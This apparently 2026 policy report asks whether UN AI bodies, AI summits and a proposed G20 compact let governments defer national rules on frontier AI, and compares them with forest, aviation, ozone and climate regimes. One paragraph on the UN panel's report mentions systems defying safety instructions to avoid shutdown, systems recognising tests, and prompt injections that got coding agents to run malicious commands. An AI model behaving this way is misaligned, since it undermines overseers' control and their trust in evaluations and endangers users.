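
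The Dialogue is "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN conference. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to narrow digital divides. Safe AI systems are one of its seven listed subjects. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments neither negotiate nor sign this summary, so it does not commit them to anything and none of them has to refuse it publicly.

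One clause goes further than the others and requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact. They are not rules, but governments will at least have to negotiate their wording.

Neither body may deal with military AI, and diplomats tightened this limit as they revised the text. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only described the Compact as covering the non-military domain. A third draft on the United Nations website excluded military uses from the resolution itself. The draft of 17 July extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording.

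The limit is awkward for frontier risks, because a criminal or an army could use the same model to find a weakness in a power grid's software. The panel is allowed to study the criminal use but not the military one. The talks in Geneva still cover autonomous weapons.

### Clause by clause against the forest forum

| | UN Forum on Forests (2000) | AI panel and Dialogue (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Up to two weeks a year | Up to two days a year |
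| Policy | "Continued policy development" | Discussion and exchange of best practices |
| Route to a treaty | Consider, within five years, the parameters of a mandate for a legal framework | None |
| Monitoring | Governments report on their progress | No duty on governments to report |
| Science | Temporary groups of experts | A standing panel with a yearly report |
| Money | Members look for ways to raise it for forests | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
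| Lifespan | Permanent | The Assembly may decide on continuation at its session of 2027–28 |

The Dialogue is an empty institution by Dimitrov's definition. It is a clearer example than the forest forum, whose mandate at least left room for developing policy and for a treaty.

The AI bodies are less suited to giving cover in other respects. Governments could leave the forest forum running without ever deciding to, but they have an occasion to close the Dialogue or give it more to do. The wording is loose, since continuation only "may be considered". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists, where participants took the mandate to cover only one more Dialogue.

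The panel is probably the more important difference. The forest forum had no one to publish a yearly account, unedited by governments, of how badly things were going. A panel that does this may increase the blame governments face for inaction rather than reduce it.

### What the panel reported in July 2026

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after its members took office. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only to May.

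The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, top scores rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel also cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, if leading systems can complete a two-hour task today, those available a year later could complete tasks of roughly 7 to 16 hours.

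Methods of control lag behind. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In the laboratory, systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, so good behaviour during an evaluation may be weak evidence of how they will behave afterwards. Outsiders can also turn agents against their users. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

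The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. So only a few governments could have taken much action on frontier AI for the UN panel and dialogue to displace.

Governments never set the risk thresholds they had planned in Seoul. The panel finds that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed the developers' own thresholds, but that there is still no outside verification or standard test.

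The panel also repeats the International AI Safety Report's warning of an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence may come too late for governments to act on it. A government that wants to wait could still quote the panel's list of gaps. For example, the panel thinks AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but cannot say how large the danger is. However, that government would have to ignore the rest of the panel's report. It would also have to ignore Guterres, who told governments at the launch "do not wait" and said they could no longer claim they did not know.

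Frontier risks take up only part of the report, which also covers classrooms, deepfakes, farming and AI toys. Before its next report, the panel plans three shorter briefs, on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but none on loss of control. The brief on instruments could still matter a good deal for frontier AI, because the panel counts more than 40 types of instrument and finds that governments and companies rarely measure what the instruments achieve.

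### Why the co-chairs recommended nothing

Reporters at the launch kept asking for recommendations. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, given that the US government had just restored access to two Anthropic models it had withdrawn. Bengio replied that this was not the panel's role. If it recommended policies, he said, "our work would become very politicized", which would damage its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as he thinks happened to some extent with the UN climate panel's summaries. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

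A reporter from the AFP news agency objected that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem and it hadn't worked. Bengio answered that, outside the panel, he and many colleagues do argue for policies. Within the UN, he said, the Dialogue had the political mandate to find agreement on what to do. Ressa said the prescriptions would come "next week in Geneva".

This is the weakest part of their case, because the panel leaves policy to the Dialogue, and Resolution 79/325 doesn't give the Dialogue the power to prescribe any. The Dialogue can only discuss policy, so neither body has to say what governments should do.

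Keeping science apart from policy is still defensible. If the panel had called for governments to license frontier models, some members would probably have withheld their agreement and some governments would probably have ignored the report. Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 members could accept, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But the separation is useful only if someone then turns the panel's findings into policy.

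The panel, too, sometimes goes beyond scientific assessment and gives policy advice. It writes that the rise of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published a critique titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not a habitual opponent of UN work on AI.

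The resolution contains real safeguards. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it encourages both companies and states to fund the two bodies, provided the gifts are public. The members include Silvio Savarese, who has been chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Their industry experience gives them knowledge of frontier AI that few academics have, which is a good reason to appoint them and also a reason to publish their disclosures.

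The panel's independence from the UN is a separate matter. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale, and later calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments and frontier developers. Both statements may be right, but the UN created the panel and supplies its secretariat. Bradley McNeil raises a related worry in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026).

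The members answer such doubts in the report, stating that they had full discretion over its content, that they do not represent any government or employer, and that the report does not represent the UN's views. Bengio's refusal to make recommendations is part of the same defence. These statements show what the members intend, but a sceptic would want to see the disclosures.

The American delegate objected to the panel on other grounds, calling it an overreach by the UN. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

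### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. On either count, far more governments took part than have endorsed any AI summit's declaration.

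The United States, which has most of the AI computing power, sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. The EU sent an official, Roberto Viola, who warned against a race to the bottom and stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

Before the meeting Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired it, had presented the Dialogue as a process meant to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The result was a summary by López and her Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

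- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, so these need sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

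None of the four deals specifically with the most capable systems. Campaign groups had asked for much more, including bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

The statement that no government can govern AI alone is the easiest to use as cover. It is true of the problem as a whole, but a minister could quote it as a reason to wait, even though a single government can regulate the developers on its own territory.

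Delegations also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements and finds no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the G-77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay put human rights law at the centre. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme, and the article suggests it could produce actual commitments. It finds very little in the statements about which forum governments should use to address AI risks to peace and security.

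### Why governments put capacity-building first

The UN consulted for six months before the Geneva session and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Capacity-building here means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions to use and oversee AI.

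The ranking is weak evidence that governments don't care much about safety. The question, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its submission, let respondents choose up to four of the resolution's seven themes as priorities for urgent action. The ranking therefore probably reflects how many respondents chose each theme. For example, if 100 governments replied, and 80 chose capacity-building and 75 chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though three quarters of them had asked for urgent action on safety.

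The result is still consistent with governments putting off action on frontier risks. Capacity-building requires money and training but does not limit any developer. Almost every country can support it, and delegates can spend two days discussing it without anyone having to oppose a safety rule. A government with frontier developers at home might find that convenient, and the Dialogue's mandate makes it easy by emphasizing development goals.

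It also fits what poorer states need. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. These governments have no leverage over American developers, but they can hope to get computing power for their universities, or staff who understand the systems their hospitals are buying.

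For these countries, capacity-building is partly a safety measure. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A country that can't test a model in its own languages has to rely on the developer's word. Not all poorer states want more talk. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in Geneva for "financing & measurable progress".

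The totals don't show which explanation is right, because governments would choose capacity-building under either one. Researchers could learn more by breaking down the submissions by country, since the United Nations has published them on its website. Deferral would look more likely if the governments with frontier developers chose capacity-building over safety, and a real difference in priorities would look more likely if the gap came from poorer states. Both explanations may also be true. Poorer states can press for capacity-building because they need it, while richer ones agree because it keeps harder subjects off the agenda.

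### Company heads at the Security Council

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can discuss military AI and adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a decision.

At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The UN launched the Dialogue the next day, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* noted that not all countries supported it.

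A year later, on 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. A briefing does not oblige the Council to decide anything. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments. The announcement followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, so the two countries did not need the UN to start talking.

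### New York, May 2027

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will co-chair it, and the panel will present its first comprehensive report there. Guterres, who has pushed for both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026, so their supporters will need to win over his successor.

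Some outsiders want the Dialogue to lead to negotiations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a "roadmap" that governments would negotiate and carry out, with annexes and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. This resembles a framework convention, and the resolution neither provides for it nor rules it out. The Assembly could ask for negotiations when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

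The consultations on common understandings come before that and will show whether governments want the Dialogue to deal with frontier risks. South Korea hosted the summit at which ministers planned thresholds for severe risk. As a co-chair, Cha can help choose the main topics and could ask governments to consider those thresholds again. Any government that didn't want them in the text would then have to object.

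## What governments did about frontier AI outside these forums

Several governments held back from regulating frontier AI at home, but they mostly gave reasons other than the AI summits and UN bodies, and others passed binding laws while the summits were going on. Both facts count against the idea that these forums displaced national rules. The United Kingdom is the main exception, because its prime minister has indicated that international principles should come before a national law.

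### Two laws passed between summits

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest ones cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

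Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The EU did not settle the question ministers raised in Seoul, though. Its code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, lets each developer define how much risk it will accept. Chatham House calls the code highly contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Developers that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, so the code's weakness matters most if the Commission is reluctant to fine American companies.

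In July 2026 the EU delayed another part of the Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems, by 16 months. These rules cover uses such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, so the delay has little bearing on frontier risk. The Commission argued that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider shift towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. These reasons can explain the delay without any role for AI summits.

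Hosting the Seoul summit didn't stop South Korea from regulating frontier AI. Its parliament passed an AI law seven months later, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Washington declines and some states legislate

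Two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, arguing that such rules held back innovation.

His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues explain that officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval. It doesn't mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for this early access is to identify covered models.

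On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary too, and no court can enforce it.

The administration is willing to restrain companies in other ways. In 2026 it barred the United Kingdom from using the latest models of major American companies until a British minister lobbied against the ban, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. In November it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. So the federal government can restrain companies on its own, but it chose not to make them manage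 frontier risks.

California eventually chose differently, but its first attempt failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering where people used them. He did not argue that the commitments companies had made in Seoul four months earlier were sufficient, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified.

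A year later he signed a narrower law that makes safety frameworks compulsory. The largest developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU can impose. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has since passed its own law.

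In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Governments make much the same argument when they say they should wait for an international standard. But Congress had not passed a national standard, and New York's governor signed her state's AI law later that month anyway.

### China and Canada

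China has regulated AI services since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but officials mainly check what the chatbot says, especially about politics. The government has also published voluntary guidance that discusses loss of human control over AI. It included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025.

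Chinese leaders emphasize international rules more than American leaders do. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that in 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems. That July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperating on innovation, and they have not said that China's own rules must wait for it. The desire to catch up with American developers is a more likely reason for China to leave frontier models lightly regulated.

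Canada is closer to the pattern critics describe. Its government introduced an AI bill in 2022 and later proposed extending it to general-purpose models, but the bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. That June, Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation so that the economy could benefit. He also said the United States and China did not want to accept constraints.

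In November 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Canada's own bill had died because of a political crisis, and Solomon's main reason for not hurrying to replace it was economic, though a Canadian critic could accuse Carney of asking the world for what his government had stopped offering at home.

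### The bill Britain has not introduced

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July, but no bill followed. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Chatham House also says the government turned its attention to American investment and a business environment closer to that in the US.

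In September 2026, two months after becoming prime minister, Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. That month, more than 70 members of Parliament asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

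On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. He said Britain's AI Security Institute had written to warn him that companies were now using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

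Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which G20 leaders would agree at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

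When the committee asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is the clearest case of a government with a frontier developer on its territory citing an international process as a reason to wait. If Britain waits for the summit, it will still have a law to write more than three years after its government first announced plans for one.

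The bill had already been stuck for two years before the G20 plan, so the plan did not cause the delay up to that point. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that ministers were also struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks to address. A cabinet divided on such questions can conveniently refer them to an international negotiation.

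Burnham is also doing more than waiting. He acknowledged that the world could not leave action until November 2027. His government is taking a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It has also set aside another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and improving cyber defences. But these measures mostly prepare potential victims and don't oblige developers to make their models safer.

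His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had promised more in October. Asked whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, he said that Britain had to work internationally but would "go further" where necessary to protect its people. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the same speech, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

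Much of the proposed compact doesn't depend on other countries. Britain could require any company that sells a frontier model there to disclose its risks, report incidents and give independent experts access. California already requires the first two. But Britain has a smaller market than the EU, and the White House had recently shown that it could cut off British access to American models. British ministers therefore have a practical reason to act with other countries, which is different from wanting cover, although either motive can lead them to make the same public argument.

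### How often governments give a forum as the reason

| | Binding rules for frontier developers | Main reasons given for doing no more |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Since August 2025 | Competitiveness; for the delayed rules, unfinished standards |
| South Korea | Since January 2026 | Companies need time to adapt |
| United States (federal) | No general law | Innovation and the race with China |
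| United Kingdom | None | Existing regulators; since late 2026, international principles first |
| China | Rules for public AI services, mainly about content | Few public explanations |
| Canada | A bill lapsed in January 2025 | Economic benefits |

Statements like Burnham's are rare. Rishi Sunak's government had wanted to understand the risks better before legislating, though it said in February 2024 that every country would eventually need to legislate.

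Some ministers did not blame an international process when they had a clear opportunity to do so. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked which governments Britain was talking to about an international regulatory approach to superintelligent AI. The reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026) described Britain's existing regulators and its cooperation with other countries on testing, and did not present an agreement as a condition for British rules. The government again emphasised existing regulators on 20 November, when it responded to a parliamentary committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation, but ten days later Burnham put international principles first.

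If AI forums had often been the reason governments held back, ministers would probably have mentioned them more. Governments have little reason to hide this motive, because waiting for a common rule sounds more responsible than giving in to industry or to Washington. In aviation, the EU openly cited ICAO's work each time it extended the suspension of its charge on foreign airlines. Ministers may still wait for a forum without announcing it, since a civil servant can delay a draft bill until after a summit without Parliament ever hearing about it.

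Officials do sometimes avoid answering smaller questions by pointing to the next meeting. In November Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security Britain would prioritise at the G20, and whether they included cyberattacks that use AI. The minister answered that the government would share full details after the next G20 summit, in Miami (Collins and Elmore, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

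### A government that defends inaction openly

Most frontier developers are American, so American policy matters more to frontier risk than that of any other country in the table. Trump does not claim to be waiting for others to act. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Two months later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

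It is hard to argue that the forums displaced American rules after January 2025. Politicians look for cover when they expect blame for inaction, but Trump presented inaction as a policy to be proud of. He also attacked the whole idea of global regulation, and so gave up most of the protection a forum could have offered him. His administration sent an adviser to the UN Dialogue in Geneva and signed the New Delhi declaration, but it rarely cites either to defend its record.

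It is less clear whether the summits gave the US government cover under Biden, since his officials supported them warmly. But Biden issued his order on reporting safety tests just before the first summit, and Congress had its own reasons for not passing a general AI law, including party divisions and heavy lobbying.

By late 2026 Trump may have had more reason to fear blame. Tech outages were spreading, and he had replaced the White House's cyber director. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. Soon afterwards Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and said it "can't wait until 2027".

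### What the United States and China have agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI without saying when it would start. The United States made no similar statement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, had supported putting AI on the agenda, arguing that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

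The US and Chinese governments held a first exchange in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. On the morning of their summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department (Associated Press, in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi urged safeguards at the summit, so Trump had at best simplified China's position.

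The next day the White House announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both governments' official statements, which match closely, though only the American one calls AI "super intelligence".

In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and hoped their dialogue would prevent misunderstandings (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The two governments could do both without placing limits on any developer.

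The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day and explained that AI "may be too super". He did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

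In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more of what armies do, but it is harder to hold anyone to it because the public has only Bessent's description. He described it two ways in one interview, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only major actions. A commander who lets software choose a target for a single drone would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

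Despite their many disagreements, the United States and China now have a channel for AI incidents, which could matter a good deal if an AI agent from one country attacks a power grid in the other. They set it up without the UN, about four months after China first announced a dialogue. The talks didn't stop the United States from tightening its chip restrictions on its own three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December and could say then what the guardrails are.

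The dialogue might later give Trump cover at home. He could answer Ansari and other critics by pointing to the guardrails he is negotiating with Xi, and the talks could go on for years. If Congress then dropped a bill because the president was handling the matter with China, a bilateral dialogue would have displaced domestic legislation, rather than the summits or the UN. There is no sign of this yet.

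### The argument for slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that developers needed to control how fast they build more capable systems. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also argued that a slowdown has to be international.

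A developer or country that slows down alone falls behind. If its rivals continue, they may build the dangerous system anyway, a little later or with less care, and the cautious side will then have less influence over it. This argument is strongest for systems that build their own successors, because a small lead could grow quickly. Slowing down together removes the disadvantage, provided each side can tell that the others are keeping to the agreement.

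How much a country can do alone depends on how far ahead its developers are. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. They could pause for three months to fix a safety problem and still be about four months ahead when they resumed. If they paused for two years, they would lose their lead unless China also paused. The claim that countries can only act together is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than against a short one.

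Bessent's remarks show a tension in the American position. He told CNBC that the United States had to keep its technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but he also thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right about chips, the United States has some room to slow down. His critics could answer that Chinese developers have built strong models with fewer chips, that they can steal or imitate American work, and that nobody knows in advance which month of a lead will matter.

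Amodei treated some steps as possible without international agreement. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. In a November sequel, he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He is not a neutral adviser, because a company can benefit from rules that also bind its competitors. But it makes sense to start, as he did, with what works alone and negotiate about the rest.

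### When "only together" is a sound condition

A useful check is to ask what a rule would achieve if no other country adopted it:

- **Incident reports.** Britain would learn about accidents and near misses even if France required no reports. Waiting for others gains little, apart from a common form that saves companies some paperwork.
- **Tests before release.** One country can make testing a condition of selling a model there. It protects its own users and sometimes everyone else's, because developers may fix the same model for every market. People can still be harmed from abroad by models that never passed the test.
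- **A long limit on how capable models may become.** A country without most of the frontier developers would achieve little alone, and one that has them could lose its lead. Here a government can reasonably insist on reciprocity.

Most of what governments have declined to require of developers belongs to the first two kinds. Burnham calls for human control over AI that improves itself, and he is right that Britain can't secure it alone. Britain could require incident reporting without other countries, but the Manchester Compact puts both measures in a single package. That could delay incident reporting until countries agree on the harder issue of human control, and the summit is a year away.

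A government that sincerely makes its action conditional on other countries also has to say what those countries must do. Other governments can test a commitment such as "We will require outside audits if the United States and China do so by the end of 2027." A minister who says only that AI is a global problem has named no partner and no date, so nothing other countries do will oblige him to act.

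Governments can also prepare in the meantime. While American officials were negotiating the Montreal Protocol, they faced court deadlines for a domestic rule on CFCs, which made their demand for a treaty more credible. Britain could introduce a bill now, with a clause that brings the most costly duties into force once the main developers' home countries adopt similar ones. The law would be ready if the compact succeeded, and Parliament could still require companies to report their accidents if it failed.

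## What makes deferral more or less likely

The IMO's members have gone 29 years without putting a price on ships' emissions, while governments moved from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol in 30 months. The table compares the six cases on points that might explain such differences. Aviation and shipping have separate rows because their outcomes differed, as do ozone and climate for the same reason. An outside option is what a state can do if the forum fails, such as acting alone or negotiating elsewhere.

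| Forum | Who proposed it | Power to decide | Who can block | Deadline, and what follows if governments miss it | Outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | United States, by Dimitrov's account, with wide support from developing countries | None | One objector, in practice | Consider a mandate for a legal framework by 2005; nothing | National timber laws, a smaller treaty | Voluntary instrument |
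| Aviation | Kyoto negotiators gave ICAO the problem | Binding rules | A majority, though members prefer consensus | Progress by 2013; EU charge would return | EU charge | Offsetting scheme, little cost so far |
| Shipping | Kyoto negotiators gave the IMO the problem | Binding rules | Just over a third of votes, or flag states with half the world's tonnage | Vote due October 2025; members adjourned | EU carbon price | Outline of a rule |
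| Ozone | UN Environment Programme | Binding protocols | For deeper cuts, a large minority | Protocol by 1987; US faced a legal deadline for its own decision | US rules and import limits | Nearly 99% of banned substances phased out |
| Climate | UN Environment Programme's head wanted a convention; US wanted a panel first | Binding protocols | One or a few objectors | New agreement by 2009; governments later chose 2015 | National targets | Three treaties, emissions near record high |
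| Autonomous weapons | France | Binding protocols | One objector | Instrument by 2028; earlier mandates led to new ones | Separate treaty, UN General Assembly | Agreed elements, no instrument |
| AI summits | United Kingdom | None | Nobody, but governments can refuse to sign | Threshold proposals by February 2025; nothing | National and state laws | Declarations, company frameworks |
| UN AI panel and Dialogue | UN advisory body | None | Unclear for the 2027 text | Common understandings in 2027; nothing | National laws, US–China talks | Preliminary report, co-chairs' summary |

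Who proposed a forum explains little about whether governments defer action. For example, American officials who wanted delay helped create a climate panel that probably hastened a treaty. Legal power doesn't explain much either, since ICAO, the IMO and the weapons convention all have it.

Deadlines distinguish the cases in the table better. In ozone and aviation, a jurisdiction with a large market had arranged, outside the forum, for something unwelcome to happen if the talks failed. In the other cases, governments faced few consequences for missing a date. But ozone had nearly every advantage at once, so the table can't show which of them led governments to act.

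A government's ability to act alone also has two opposite effects. It can shorten deferral, because the government can threaten to use it, but it also gives the government something to put off in favour of the forum. The EU's suspended charge on foreign airlines probably had both effects.

### When one country can block

Under a consensus rule, governments that want stronger action have to accept whatever the least willing government will tolerate, or get no agreement at all. Most accept, which is how the weapons talks reached their sixth mandate.

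Majority voting doesn't always prevent delay, though. Opponents of the IMO's framework could not veto it, so they pressured undecided governments until a majority voted to adjourn. Consensus can also protect strong rules, as when it blocked the weaker protocol on cluster munitions. The voting rule seems to matter most when opponents are few and can't intimidate other governments, since powerful opponents have other ways to stop a decision.

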